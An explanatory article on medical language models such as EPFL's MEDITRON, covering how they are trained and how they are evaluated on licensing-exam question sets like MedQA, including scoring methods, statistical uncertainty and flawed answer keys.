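# Medical language models such as MEDITRON and their testing on licensing-exam questions

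## Medical language models and licensing exams

A medical language model is a computer program that reads and writes text and is adapted to medicine. It is usually meant to help staff look up a disease, weigh possible diagnoses or answer general questions about health. Researchers mostly compare these models by their accuracy on multiple-choice questions in the style of the exams that doctors must pass before they can practise. These scores are easy to produce and rank, but it is harder to tell how much they have to do with treating actual patients, and most of the argument about these models is about that question.

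MEDITRON is a family of medical language models developed by EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, with researchers at Yale and elsewhere. *MEDITRON-70B* (2023), by Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues, describes how they further trained Llama 2, a general model from Meta, on medical papers and treatment guidelines. They released two sizes that November. EPFL's announcement, *A large language model for medical knowledge* (2023), presented MEDITRON as the best open medical model in the world, designed to help guide clinical decisions. The researchers were more guarded in the paper's safety advisory, where they recommend against using MEDITRON in medical applications without much more adaptation and testing, including randomised controlled trials in real practice. They write that the model is "not yet adapted to deliver this knowledge appropriately, safely".

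### How a language model becomes a medical one

Language models process text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given some text, a model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary (about 32,000 tokens for Llama 2) comes next. The model's parameters are the numbers that determine these probabilities, and the larger MEDITRON has 70 billion of them.

In pretraining, the long first round of training, the model runs over existing text and a training program corrects its predictions. For example, after the first five words of "Lack of vitamin C causes scurvy", the model might give "scurvy" (treated here as a single token for simplicity) a probability of 0.1. The program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 2.3 (at a probability of 0.5 it would be 0.7). It then shifts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty. Nobody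 has to label anything, because the right answer is already in the text. To keep lowering the penalty over billions of tokens, a model has to pick up grammar, many facts, and at least some of the patterns by which people reason from one fact to another.

A general model that has been through this process can serve as the base for a medical one. Developers adapt it in three main ways, which they often combine.

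Continued pretraining, or domain-adaptive pretraining, continues next-word prediction on a large body of raw text from one field. For example, when training on a malaria guideline, the model might have to predict the word "combination" after "treat uncomplicated falciparum malaria with artemisinin-based". All the parameters can change. Mary-Anne Hartley, the Yale professor who co-leads the MEDITRON project, argues in Meta's *Meditron* (2024) that this helps the model retain as much medical knowledge as possible. The model may lose some of its earlier abilities, so developers may mix in a little general text, called replay data.

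Fine-tuning is a later and much smaller round of training on examples of questions with their answers. In one example from Hernández Cano and colleagues, the model has to choose the ultrasound finding most strongly associated with aneuploidy, an abnormal number of chromosomes, from choroid plexus cyst, nuchal translucency, cystic hygroma and single umbilical artery. The correct answer is cystic hygroma. Training penalises errors only in the answer, so the model is trained to answer questions rather than write them. MEDITRON's continued pretraining used tens of billions of tokens, whereas the training part of MedQA, a public set of questions in the style of the US licensing exam, holds about 10,000 questions. According to Meta, the MEDITRON team fine-tuned a medical version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model within 24 hours of its release in April 2024.

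Prompting changes a model's output through the text the user types, without changing its parameters. In few-shot prompting, the user shows the model a few solved examples before the real question. A user could write "Toddler, barking cough, noisy breathing in: croup", then "Teenager, sore throat, swollen neck glands, weeks of fatigue: glandular fever", and then a new set of symptoms ending in a colon. A model that continues the pattern will fill in a diagnosis. The examples affect its answers only while they stay in the prompt. Hernández Cano and colleagues gave five solved exam questions to the 70-billion-parameter MEDITRON and three to the 7-billion-parameter version, which can take in only 2,048 tokens at a time.

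### Open weights, full openness, and who wants them

An open-weight model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, though its training data may be secret. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code.

Everyone involved in MEDITRON described the project as open source, and EPFL released the weights, the training software and as much of its guideline collection as the publishers' terms allowed. But MEDITRON is built on Llama 2, and Meta has not disclosed what it trained Llama 2 on. *MeditronFO* (2026), the paper on MEDITRON's successor, makes the same criticism of every major open-weight base model used in earlier medical work, including Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3. It argues that the hidden data and training recipe determine which clinical knowledge and biases the base model has absorbed, so careful, public medical training on top cannot make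 the whole model open. By that standard, the 2023 MEDITRON is open-weight rather than open-source.

Open weights are enough for a hospital that only wants to run a model, and the most obvious reason to run its own copy is privacy. Staff who use a commercial model over the internet send their patients' details to another company's computers. With a downloaded model, the notes can stay in the building. EPFL's *Model Card for Meditron-7B-v1.0*, the information sheet for the smaller MEDITRON, includes commands for starting the model on one's own machine and the same warning against medical use as the paper. At two bytes per parameter, the 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes, which fits on one good graphics card. The 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes and needs several cards.

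Those figures are also relevant to cost. EPFL said one reason to specialise was that a model limited to a single field can be smaller. A hospital that downloads a model pays no fee per question, but it must pay for the hardware and for someone to maintain it. Whether this is cheaper than paying per question probably depends on how much the staff use the model.

The MEDITRON team worked closely with the International Committee of the Red Cross and included advice for poor and war-torn regions, as well as rich ones, in its collection of guidelines. Hartley told Meta that the places with the fewest resources have the most to gain from such models and are the least represented in them. With open weights, a humanitarian group working in such a place can adapt an existing model to its own patients instead of building one from scratch, and can run it where the internet connection is poor.

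EPFL describes most medical AI systems as proprietary, with hidden training data and design choices that make independent review "virtually impossible". Open weights help somewhat, because outsiders can repeat a test on exactly the same model, whereas the provider of an online service may change its model from one month to the next. But open weights don't let anyone search the training data, which matters particularly for exam scores. If the test questions were in the training data, a problem researchers call contamination, a high score may reflect memory. Outsiders can check for this only if the model is fully open, including its training data.

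### The exam that doctors take

Most of these scores are based on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) and the National Board of Medical Examiners own the exam, which has three parts, called Steps. The pass rates in the table come from USMLE's *Performance Data* and cover first-time test takers from US MD-granting schools.

| Step | Usual time | What it assesses | Format | First-time pass rate |
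|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Second or third year of medical school | Applying the basic sciences to medicine: mechanisms of health, disease and treatment | About 280 multiple-choice questions | 93% (2025) |
| Step 2 Clinical Knowledge | Third or fourth year | Applying clinical knowledge to patient care under supervision | About 318 multiple-choice questions | 98% (2024–25) |
| Step 3 | During hospital training after graduation | Applying knowledge in unsupervised practice, mainly with outpatients | About 412 multiple-choice questions and 13 computer-based case simulations | 96% (2025) |

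The USMLE does not fail a fixed share of examinees. According to its *Scores & Transcripts* page, examinees typically need to answer about 60 percent of the questions correctly, though the exact figure varies by Step and by version of the exam. Papers on medical models often borrow this number. Hernández Cano and colleagues, for instance, use 60 percent as the human pass mark on MedQA. The comparison is loose, because MedQA is not an official version of any Step and nobody has set a pass mark for it the way the examiners do for the USMLE.

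Until 2020 the exam had another part, Step 2 Clinical Skills, which examinees took in person. *The Introduction of Clinical Skills Assessment* (2005), by Hawkins, Swanson, Dillon and colleagues, who helped to run the test, describes its format. From June 2004 each examinee saw about 12 people trained to portray a patient with a common and important medical problem. The examinee took a history, did a physical examination, talked with the patient and then wrote up the findings, with a first list of tests to order. The "patients" used a checklist to record what the examinee had asked and examined, and they rated the examinee's communication. A physician graded the note.

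The examiners suspended this exam in March 2020 because of COVID-19, and on 26 January 2021 USMLE (2021) announced that it would not come back. In a USMLE (2021) podcast, officials explained that they could not build a clearly better online version in the time they had given themselves, and that cost and doubts about the exam's value also contributed to the decision. *What the elimination of a major medical licensing exam*, an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), reports that 95 percent of examinees from US and Canadian MD schools passed at the first attempt in 2019, when the fee had reached $1,300. Many students were delighted by the decision, but many teachers were not, and one regretted losing the only nationwide measure of such basic skills.

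Since March 2020, the USMLE has not tested in person whether future doctors can take a history, examine a patient, identify possible diagnoses from their findings, or talk with a patient. Computer-based parts of the exam still test some of these skills. The USMLE program points to the case simulations in Step 3 and additional communication questions in Step 1, but acknowledges that they do not replace the in-person exam.

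This gap is acceptable in the exam because a licence has other requirements. FSMB's *About Physician Licensure* describes them. A candidate needs a medical degree, which usually takes four years after college, and every state board also requires at least one year of postgraduate training, with some requiring two or three. Nearly all new doctors enter residency, a period of hospital training that lasts roughly three to seven years, and they spend the early part of it practising under supervision on a limited permit. Boards also check criminal records and fitness to practise. (Osteopathic doctors, who hold a DO degree, usually take a parallel exam, the COMLEX-USA.) Teachers and senior doctors have therefore also watched a person who passes the USMLE work with patients, or soon will. A language model with the same score has no such record, which is the main reason for caution in interpreting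 its score as one would a person's.

### Putting an exam question to a model

The tester gives the model an instruction, followed by the question and its lettered options. For MedQA, Hernández Cano and colleagues began the instruction with "You are a medical doctor taking the US Medical Licensing Examination" and then asked the model to choose one answer in line with current guidelines. The question writer has already selected the relevant facts, and the right answer is among the options. Random guessing earns an average of 25 percent with four options and 20 percent with five.

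The quickest way to get a model's answer is to take its most probable next token. After the ultrasound question above, the model might give the token for C a probability of 0.41, B 0.38, A 0.12 and D 0.06, with the remainder spread over the rest of the vocabulary. The tester records C, which is right, and the model earns a full point, as it would have with a probability of 0.99. Accuracy therefore doesn't measure how close the model came to choosing another answer. Hernández Cano and colleagues took the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, so a model that put some other word first would be wrong. Another common rule compares only the probabilities of the option letters, so the model always picks one of them. The two rules can give the same model different scores.

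Alternatively, the tester can have the model write out its reasoning first, a technique called chain of thought. The tester adds a phrase such as "Let's think step-by-step" after the question, the model writes a paragraph or so, and the tester extracts the chosen letter from it. This can help because each token the model writes becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next one. A model that has already written that cystic hygroma often accompanies Turner syndrome, in which one sex chromosome is missing, is more likely to choose C than a model that has to answer immediately. For the same reason, an early mistake can lead to errors in the rest of the paragraph.

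Self-consistency voting builds on having the model write out its reasoning. The program draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, rather than always choosing the most probable one, so its reasoning on the same question varies somewhat each time. Hernández Cano and colleagues drew five answers per question and took the most common one. This takes five times as much computation as a single written answer, and it differs from the exam itself, where each candidate submits one set of answers.

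## MedQA and the other exam question sets

Most papers on medical language models report a score on MedQA. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced it to test whether a program could find the relevant passages in a collection of medical textbooks and reason from them to an answer. The questions come from licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. Researchers now usually use "MedQA" to mean the English part, which has 12,723 questions.

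Jin and colleagues describe the questions as a mix of real and mock exam questions, all free to read online. For the English part they list three sources, MedBullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio, which are websites where students practise for the USMLE. The examiners keep the live exam's questions confidential, so "USMLE-style" is the right description, although many papers say "USMLE". The MedQA questions were on the public web before anyone tested a model with them, which is one reason to worry about contamination.

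After removing duplicates, Jin and colleagues randomly split the questions into 10,178 for training, 1,272 for development (choosing settings while building a model) and 1,273 for testing. A published MedQA score is normally the percentage of the test questions that a model answers correctly.

The questions had five options on the websites. To comply with fair-use rules, Jin and colleagues shuffled the options and randomly deleted one wrong option from each question. Researchers use both the four-option and the five-option version. The four-option version is easier, partly because a random guess is more likely to be right and partly because the deleted option is sometimes the most tempting wrong answer.

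The best program in 2020, BioBERT-Large, scored 36.7 percent on the English test questions. Its developers had trained this small language model on biomedical papers, and Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned it on the training questions. A search engine that picked the option with the best textbook match scored 36.1 percent. Two medical experts judged that the textbooks contained enough to answer 88 of 100 sampled questions, so the textbooks were not the main problem. But when doctors checked the 25 passages that the search engine ranked highest for each of 100 questions, they found nothing useful for 68 questions.

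### One question, step by step

An example from Jin and colleagues shows why searching was so hard. A 57-year-old man has had weakness in his right arm and leg for two months and has started to fall. Some of his relatives have had muscle or joint problems. His right forearm has wasted, and the reflexes in that arm are weak. His right leg is stiff and has a positive Babinski sign, meaning the big toe turns up when a doctor strokes the sole. The examinee has to choose what is most likely associated with the cause: HLA-B8, HLA-DR2 (both variants of immune-system genes), a mutation in the SOD1 gene, a mutation in the SMN1 gene, or a viral infection.

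The examinee first has to diagnose the disease, which the question doesn't name. A wasted forearm with weak reflexes suggests damage to the lower motor neurons, the nerve cells that run from the spinal cord to the muscles. A stiff leg with a Babinski sign suggests damage to the upper motor neurons, which run from the brain down to the spinal cord. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) damages both. The examinee then needs to know that mutations in SOD1, the correct answer, cause some inherited cases of ALS.

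SMN1 is the most misleading wrong option. Mutations in it cause spinal muscular atrophy, which also destroys motor neurons, but only the lower ones, and usually starts in childhood. HLA-DR2 is associated with multiple sclerosis and HLA-B8 with myasthenia gravis, both autoimmune diseases. Polio, a viral infection, can waste a limb, but it mainly attacks the lower motor neurons. If the random deletion had removed SMN1, a model that had only worked out that the disease was inherited and affected motor neurons would probably still have chosen SOD1.

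Jin and colleagues sampled 100 of the English questions and found that 98 described a patient and two asked for a single fact. In their sample of 100 questions from mainland China, 75 asked for a single fact. Their best program scored 70.1 percent on the mainland China part of the dataset.

A model can choose the right answer despite faulty knowledge or reasoning. In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022) had a medical expert read 50 answers to MedQA questions in which InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, wrote out its reasoning. The model chose the right option in 16 of them, but the expert found wrong or insufficient knowledge in four of those 16 and a faulty reasoning step in two. On another question, about a boy with sickle cell disease, the model correctly chose "missense mutation" as the cause of his illness but diagnosed the wrong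 disease.

### MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the medical part of MMLU

*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) presents a much larger set of 193,155 questions built around two Indian exams, AIIMS PG and NEET PG, which medical graduates take to compete for places in postgraduate training. The questions cover 21 subjects and average about 13 words, against about 117 in MedQA. One asks which of four options is a tool for gene editing (the answer is CRISPR). MedMCQA therefore mostly tests recall of single facts, while MedQA tests more of a model's ability to use several facts together.

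Pal and colleagues divided the set by exam instead of at random because exams sometimes repeat similar questions. The training part consists of mock exams and online test series, the development part of 4,183 questions from NEET PG, and the test part of 6,150 questions from AIIMS PG. A random split, like the one in MedQA, can put one version of a question in the training part and a near-copy in the test part, which raises the scores of models that have merely seen a similar question in training.

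Pal and colleagues did not publish the answers to the MedMCQA test questions, so researchers must submit their model's answers to a leaderboard to get an official test score. Most instead report accuracy on the validation questions, which have public answers. Developers are supposed to use these questions to try out prompts and settings, so a team that reports its best result on them may overstate its model's accuracy. Codex, an OpenAI model that Liévin and colleagues tested, scored 59.7 percent on 1,000 validation questions and 62.7 percent on the official test, although Pal and colleagues considered the test's AIIMS questions more complex. With only 1,000 validation questions, the three-point gap could be due to chance.

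PubMedQA draws on PubMed, the US index of biomedical papers. The model receives a research question with an abstract from a published study and must answer yes, no or maybe. One question is whether counting the small follicles in a woman's ovaries predicts the outcome of IVF better than her age and hormone levels do. The set has 500 test questions. Because the evidence is in the prompt, PubMedQA mainly tests how well a model reads a study, and doing well on it can take much less medical knowledge than MedQA requires.

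MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a general test with 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law. Researchers report results on its medical subjects as MMLU-Medical. These are commonly anatomy, clinical knowledge, college biology, college medicine, medical genetics and professional medicine, which together have 1,089 test questions. Some papers add subjects such as virology or nutrition, so two MMLU-Medical scores may not cover the same questions. Professional medicine, with 272 USMLE-style test questions, is the most similar to MedQA but easier. In tests by Liévin and colleagues, Codex scored about 70 percent on professional medicine and about 56 percent on MedQA.

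| Question set | What it mainly tests | Questions usually scored | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Diagnosis and next steps in a described patient | 1,273 (test) | 4 or 5 |
| MedMCQA | Medical facts in 21 subjects | 4,183 (validation), or a sample of them | 4 |
| PubMedQA | Reading a research abstract | 500 (test) | yes, no, maybe |
| MMLU-Medical | Textbook and exam knowledge | 1,089 for six subjects | 4 |
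| MedXpertQA | Specialist-level cases, some with images | about 4,460 | 10 for text questions, 5 with images |

The last row is *MedXpertQA* (2025), by Zuo and colleagues, a newer and harder set that many researchers now add to the older ones. Its text questions have ten options, so guessing earns only 10 percent. *Medmarks* (2026), by Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, ran 61 models on 30 medical tests, and MedXpertQA was the hardest of those that a program can mark automatically. The average score was about 24 percent, compared with 78 percent on MedQA and 66 percent on MedMCQA. Those averages include many small models, so they are a better guide to the relative difficulty of the sets than to what the strongest models can do.

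### Where the human scores come from

Papers usually compare MedQA scores with two human figures, 60 percent for a pass and 87 percent for an expert. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), for example, takes both from Liévin and colleagues, who list them as reference values and did not test any doctors on MedQA themselves.

The 60 percent is the USMLE's rough pass mark, and deleting an option should raise it a little. An examinee who knows the answers to half the questions and guesses the rest would score 60 percent with five options (50 plus a fifth of the other 50) and 62.5 percent with four (50 plus a quarter of 50). On this simple model, a score of 60 percent on the four-option MedQA would be just short of a pass.

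The 87 percent figure is much less reliable. Liévin and colleagues give the same pair of figures, 60 and 87, for MMLU's professional medicine questions. Their own results show that the MMLU questions are much easier, at least for Codex, so doctors are very unlikely to score exactly 87 percent on both sets. The figure is best read as a rough estimate of how a strong candidate does on the real exam. Jin and colleagues had deliberately given no human score for MedQA because, they argued, the best students get almost full marks while weaker ones fail. Nananukul and Kejriwal call expert-level performance on MedQA "a firm claim", but only the models' scores in that comparison are well established.

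The expert score usually cited for MedMCQA is 90 percent, which Pal and colleagues describe as the average mark of the exams' "merit candidates". These are the top scorers in a competitive exam, so the figure is weak evidence of how practising doctors would score.

MedXpertQA has the best-supported human score. It comes from the recorded answers of medical students and trainees preparing for licensing exams, who got about 42 to 45 percent of the original questions right, depending on the part of the set. A large share of the questions had at least 500 responses each, and some had up to 238,000. However, Zuo and colleagues later reworded the questions and changed the options, and assumed that this made little difference to people. The score is labeled "Expert (Pre-Licensed)", so a model that exceeds it has outperformed trainees rather than specialists.

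### Six years of scores

The table shows the main steps in accuracy, in percent. The 2022 and 2023 figures come from Liévin and colleagues, and the 2026 figures from Nananukul and Kejriwal.

| Year | Model | MedQA | MedMCQA (validation) | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | BioBERT-Large | 36.7 | – | – |
| 2022 | Best fine-tuned model on each set | 50.3 | 52.9 | 78.2 |
| 2022 | Codex | 60.2 | 59.7 | 78.2 |
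| 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.1 | 73.7 | 81.2 or 77.4 |
| 2026 | Best of 14 models on each set | 94.7 | 83.8 | 81.6 |

The best fine-tuned model on MedQA in 2022 was PubMedGPT, trained on biomedical text. Codex, which had no specifically medical training, scored about ten points higher when Liévin and colleagues gave it five solved examples and took a vote over 100 sampled answers to each question. With a single written answer per question, Codex scored 56.2 percent. Some of the progress in reported scores therefore comes from using more computation on each question.

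Scores rose fastest over the next few months. Google's Med-PaLM, a model adapted to medicine, scored 67.2 percent on MedQA. In May 2023, *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, by Singhal, Tu and colleagues, reported 86.5 percent for Med-PaLM 2, the successor to Med-PaLM. GPT-4, a general model, was already at about the same level. Nori and colleagues (2023), in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, also tested GPT-4 on two sets of official USMLE practice material, which are closer to the real exam than MedQA. It beat the passing score by more than 20 points without any special prompting.

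In September 2026 Nananukul and Kejriwal ran fourteen models on the same MedQA test questions. Qwen 3.7 Plus, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna tied for the highest score at 94.7 percent. Qwen 3.5 9B, which has only 9 billion parameters, scored 91.9 percent, beating GPT-4's 2023 score. The lowest score was 67.5 percent, from Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

MedQA is saturated, meaning its scores can no longer separate the best models. All twelve models in the main comparison answered the same 668 of its 1,273 questions correctly, and all twelve got another 12 wrong. Only the remaining 593 questions can affect their ranking, and the leading models agree on most of those.

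Despite saturation, the models still miss some questions in this style. Nananukul and Kejriwal also used 303 questions in the style of USMLE Steps 2 and 3 from MedBullets, one of the sites that supplied MedQA. Every model scored between 5.5 and 16.2 points lower on them than on MedQA. The MedBullets questions may be harder, or the models may be more familiar with MedQA. When the researchers removed all the answer choices, average accuracy on the three exam sets fell by about 31 points.

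Scores on PubMedQA have barely risen, from 78.2 percent in 2022 to 81.6 percent in 2026. The starting point for recent progress is unclear, because Liévin and colleagues give GPT-4's score as 81.2 percent in their main table and 77.4 percent in their appendix. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters was 27 points behind the best model on MedQA but less than four points behind on PubMedQA.

Part of the explanation is probably the yes, no or maybe format. All twelve models missed the same 42 of the 500 questions, or 8.4 percent, compared with less than 1 percent on MedQA. In one of them, the official answer is that a standard scale of daily functioning is on its own an adequate measure of outcome after a stroke, but all twelve answered no. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that the answers to many of the 42 depended on whether a qualified finding counts as "yes" or "maybe", which is often a matter of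 judgement that better medical knowledge doesn't settle.

### How much a score can vary by chance

The 1,273 test questions are a sample of all the questions that someone could have written in this style. A different sample would have given a somewhat different score. If a model answers a proportion p of such questions correctly in the long run, and the test has n questions, the standard error of its score is

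√(p(1 − p) / n).

For a score of 70 percent, close to the best that MEDITRON reached on MedQA, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,273), or about 1.3 points. The 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors, or 2.5 points, either side, from about 67.5 to 72.5 percent. At 94.7 percent, this margin shrinks to about 1.2 points, because scores vary less when a model is nearly always right. The margin is wider on smaller question sets. For a score of 80 percent, it is about 3.5 points on PubMedQA and nearly 5 on MMLU's professional medicine questions.

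This is enough to undo some headlines. Codex passed the 60 percent mark by 0.2 points, which is about three questions.

To choose a prompt for InstructGPT, Liévin and colleagues tried 30 versions on 100 development questions, where the standard error is about 5 points. Two elaborate prompts, one of which told the model to work through the possible diagnoses, scored 48 percent, while the plain "Let's think step by step" scored 40 percent. On the full test set, the plain prompt scored 47.1 percent and the elaborate ones scored 46.0 and 45.1 percent, so the eight-point lead on the development questions was mostly or entirely due to chance.

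When two models answer the same questions, their scores can be compared more precisely than their separate confidence intervals suggest, because much of the chance variation affects both. The comparison depends on the questions that only one model gets right. If one model correctly answers 113 questions that the other misses, and misses 87 that the other gets right, it leads by 26 questions, or 2.0 points. The standard error of that difference is about the square root of 113 + 87, which is 14 questions, or 1.1 points. It would have been about 1.8 points if the models had taken different sets of questions. The 2.0-point lead still falls just short of two standard errors, the usual standard for ruling out chance. Readers can't do this calculation when a paper reports only the two totals.

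### Wrong answer keys

The standard error reflects only the variation that comes from which questions are in the test. It does not account for errors in the official answers, some of which are wrong. For a 2024 paper on Med-Gemini, a medical version of Google's Gemini models, researchers had clinicians relabel the MedQA test questions because some lacked information needed to answer them and others had doubtful answers.

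Nananukul and Kejriwal looked at the 107 questions from their four sets that all twelve models got wrong. Of these, 48 came from MedMCQA and only 12 from MedQA. In 94 of the 107, at least eight models chose the same "wrong" answer. Some of the questions are plainly broken. One refers to a figure that isn't in the data, and a MedMCQA question about a child's molar has garbled options.

They then had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the official answers to 612 questions without seeing what the tested models had chosen. A second reviewer, under instructions to defend the official answer, checked every objection. The results differed sharply between the three groups of questions:

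| Questions | Number audited | Official answer still in doubt after both checks |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve models got them wrong | 107 | 65 |
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 |
| All twelve models got them right (random sample) | 60 | 0 |

Only 22 of the 125 doubtful answers in the key were outright wrong. Most of the others were for questions that were ambiguous or had a second answer that was just as defensible. Removing all 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and left the ranking almost unchanged, so flawed keys matter more for judging how close models are to a perfect score than for comparing them.

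The audit's main weakness is that no clinician checked it. Models trained on much of the same web text can share a mistake and wrongly flag a correct answer. Wrong official answers that all the models have learned to repeat are harder to find. The audit found none in its sample of 60, but a sample of that size can't rule out a rate of up to about 5 percent.

The best models now miss about 68 of MedQA's 1,273 test questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite an estimate that 6.49 percent of the questions in MMLU contain errors. If MedQA had the same rate, about 83 of its test questions would be faulty, more than the best models get wrong.

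## How MEDITRON-70B was trained

Hernández Cano and colleagues prepared MEDITRON for these question sets in two stages. They first continued Llama 2's next-word training on GAP-Replay, a collection of guidelines, abstracts, papers and replay data. They then fine-tuned the resulting model separately for each test. Their paper and EPFL's code repository give enough detail to check several of their choices.

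### What went into the corpus

The researchers set aside about 1.4 billion of GAP-Replay's 48.1 billion tokens to monitor training, and trained on the other 46.7 billion. Meta had trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens, so the medical training added a little over 2 percent to that total.

| Part of the corpus | Documents | Training tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full medical papers | 4.9 million | 40.7 billion | 87% |
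| Abstracts of other papers | 15.7 million | 5.5 billion | 12% |
| Clinical guidelines | 41,000 | 107 million | 0.2% |
| General text (replay) | 494,000 | 420 million | 0.9% |

The papers and abstracts come from S2ORC, a large collection of academic papers from the search engine Semantic Scholar. Most of the full papers are from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. When S2ORC had no full text, the researchers used the abstract. They collected nothing published after August 2023.

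The clinical practice guidelines are the most distinctive part of the training data. These are official or professional recommendations on how to diagnose or treat a condition, usually written by a panel of experts who have reviewed the research. Hernández Cano and colleagues collected 46,469 documents from 16 sources, looking for free, English-language material in a format regular enough for a program to extract reliably.

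However, most of these documents are not guidelines in the usual sense. WikiDoc, a medical encyclopaedia written by volunteers, supplied 33,058 of them and about half of the tokens. Another 6,548 came from Drugs.com, and 1,100 are pages for patients from the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. According to the paper's list of sources, the remaining 4,900 or so documents contain about 43 million tokens, less than 0.1 percent of the corpus. They include 1,656 from NICE, which writes guidance for England's health service, 223 from the World Health Organization and 49 from the Red Cross.

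EPFL could legally republish only eight of the 16 sources. Those eight hold about 36,000 of the documents. For the other eight, it published the programs that collect and clean the pages.

### Cleaning the text

The researchers removed author lists, acknowledgements, bibliographies and web addresses from the research papers so that the model wouldn't learn to imitate them. They put each paper's title at the top and marked its section headings. They removed duplicate papers by comparing PubMed identification numbers, and duplicate guidelines by comparing titles.

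Citations were harder to clean because sentences in medical papers often end with a number that refers to the bibliography. Without the bibliography, the number is meaningless, and a model trained on millions of such sentences would learn to put meaningless numbers after its own statements. The researchers therefore replaced each number with the cited paper's title, cut to 12 words, and the main author's surname. They added two special tokens to the model's vocabulary to mark where each citation begins and ends. Galactica, an earlier model for scientific text, used a similar method. This method doesn't stop a model from inventing references, because next-word training rewards a probable title whether or not the paper exists.

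The researchers kept the papers' figure captions and replaced each mention of a figure in the text with its number and a shortened caption. They discarded the contents of tables because the extraction software had garbled them. Clinical trials often report their main results in tables, so for many trials the training data included only the results repeated in the text.

### Catastrophic forgetting and replay

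Continued pretraining can damage what a model already knows, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. All of a model's abilities depend on the same parameters, so changing them to predict medical papers better may also make the model worse at, say, following a conversation. Because medical papers contain hardly any conversations, this decline barely increases the model's prediction error during training, and the training does not correct it.

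Replay data offsets some of that penalty. Hernández Cano and colleagues mixed in 420 million tokens from RedPajama, an open imitation of the Llama models' training data that includes web pages, books, Wikipedia and computer code. On average, only about five of the 512 passages in each training batch for the 70-billion-parameter model were general text.

### Splitting the model over 128 processors

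EPFL trained the large model on 128 Nvidia A100 graphics processors (GPUs), in 16 machines with eight each. An A100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Running a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 140 gigabytes, and training takes far more because the program also stores, for each parameter, the current correction and two running averages of earlier corrections. At four bytes per number, the parameters and these additional values take up roughly 1,120 gigabytes, the total memory of 14 A100s, not counting intermediate results.

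The researchers therefore split the model in two ways. Llama 2 70B processes text in 80 successive layers, and each layer mostly multiplies large tables of numbers. In tensor parallelism, the eight GPUs in a machine each hold an eighth of every table and multiply their own part. They must exchange results several times per layer, which is practical only over the very fast connections inside one machine.

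Pipeline parallelism divides the model's layers across eight machines, ten on each. The first machine runs some text through its ten layers and sends the result to the second. While the second machine works on it, the first starts on the next piece of text. This suits the slower connections between machines, because each machine only has to pass its results to the next.

The two methods together spread one copy of the model over 64 GPUs. The other 64 GPUs hold a second copy, which trains on different text at the same time (data parallelism). After every step, the two copies combine their corrections, so they stay identical.

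Each training step used 512 passages of 4,096 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. Two copies of the model each took 256 passages and processed them two at a time. Processing four at a time would have kept the pipeline busier but needed too much memory. According to the paper, the whole run took 23,000 steps.

The cluster processed 40,200 tokens a second, about 42 percent of the processors' theoretical maximum and similar to other training runs of this size. At that speed, 46.7 billion tokens would take about 1.16 million seconds, or 13.4 days, which is close to the 332 hours (13.8 days) that Hernández Cano and colleagues give in their appendix. Over 128 GPUs, 332 hours amount to about 42,500 GPU-hours.

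The compute reported for MEDITRON-7B, the smaller model, is implausibly low. EPFL's model card lists 73.6 hours on eight GPUs, or 589 GPU-hours, but eight A100s would have had to run at about three times their theoretical maximum to get through the corpus in that time. The settings on the same card are for 64 GPUs, which would make the speed plausible and the total compute about eight times the reported figure.

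### Choosing the mixture

Before the long training run, Hernández Cano and colleagues compared six mixtures of text on the 7-billion-parameter model. They continued pretraining the model separately on each mixture, fine-tuned each resulting model on the tests' training questions, and took its most probable next token as the answer. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last column is calculated from the others. MMLU-Medical here covers nine subjects and 1,862 questions.

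| Training text | MMLU-Medical | PubMedQA | MedMCQA | MedQA | Average | Average without PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 2 7B) | 53.7 | 61.8 | 54.4 | 44.0 | 53.5 | 50.7 |
| Papers | 55.6 | 62.8 | 54.5 | 45.4 | 54.6 | 51.8 |
| Papers, weighted by quality | 55.2 | 61.6 | 57.2 | 44.9 | 54.7 | 52.4 |
| Papers and replay | 56.4 | 63.2 | 58.1 | 46.9 | 56.2 | 53.8 |
| Papers, replay, 2 billion tokens of code | 54.1 | 64.2 | 58.0 | 45.8 | 55.5 | 52.6 |
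| Papers, replay, 10 billion tokens of code | 55.8 | 58.0 | 47.2 | 35.1 | 49.0 | 46.0 |
| Papers, abstracts, guidelines, replay (chosen) | 54.2 | 74.4 | 59.2 | 47.9 | 58.9 | 53.8 |

Replay raised the average by 1.6 points. The researchers write that it helped on every test except MedMCQA, but in their own figures MedMCQA gained the most, 3.6 points. They also ran the chosen mixture twice with different learning rates (the size of the corrections) towards the end, and the two runs differed by about two points on MMLU-Medical and on PubMedQA. Replay improved all four scores, so it probably helped, though the effect is not much larger than that variation. None of the four tests measures general ability, so the trial provides little evidence about forgetting, the problem that replay is meant to solve.

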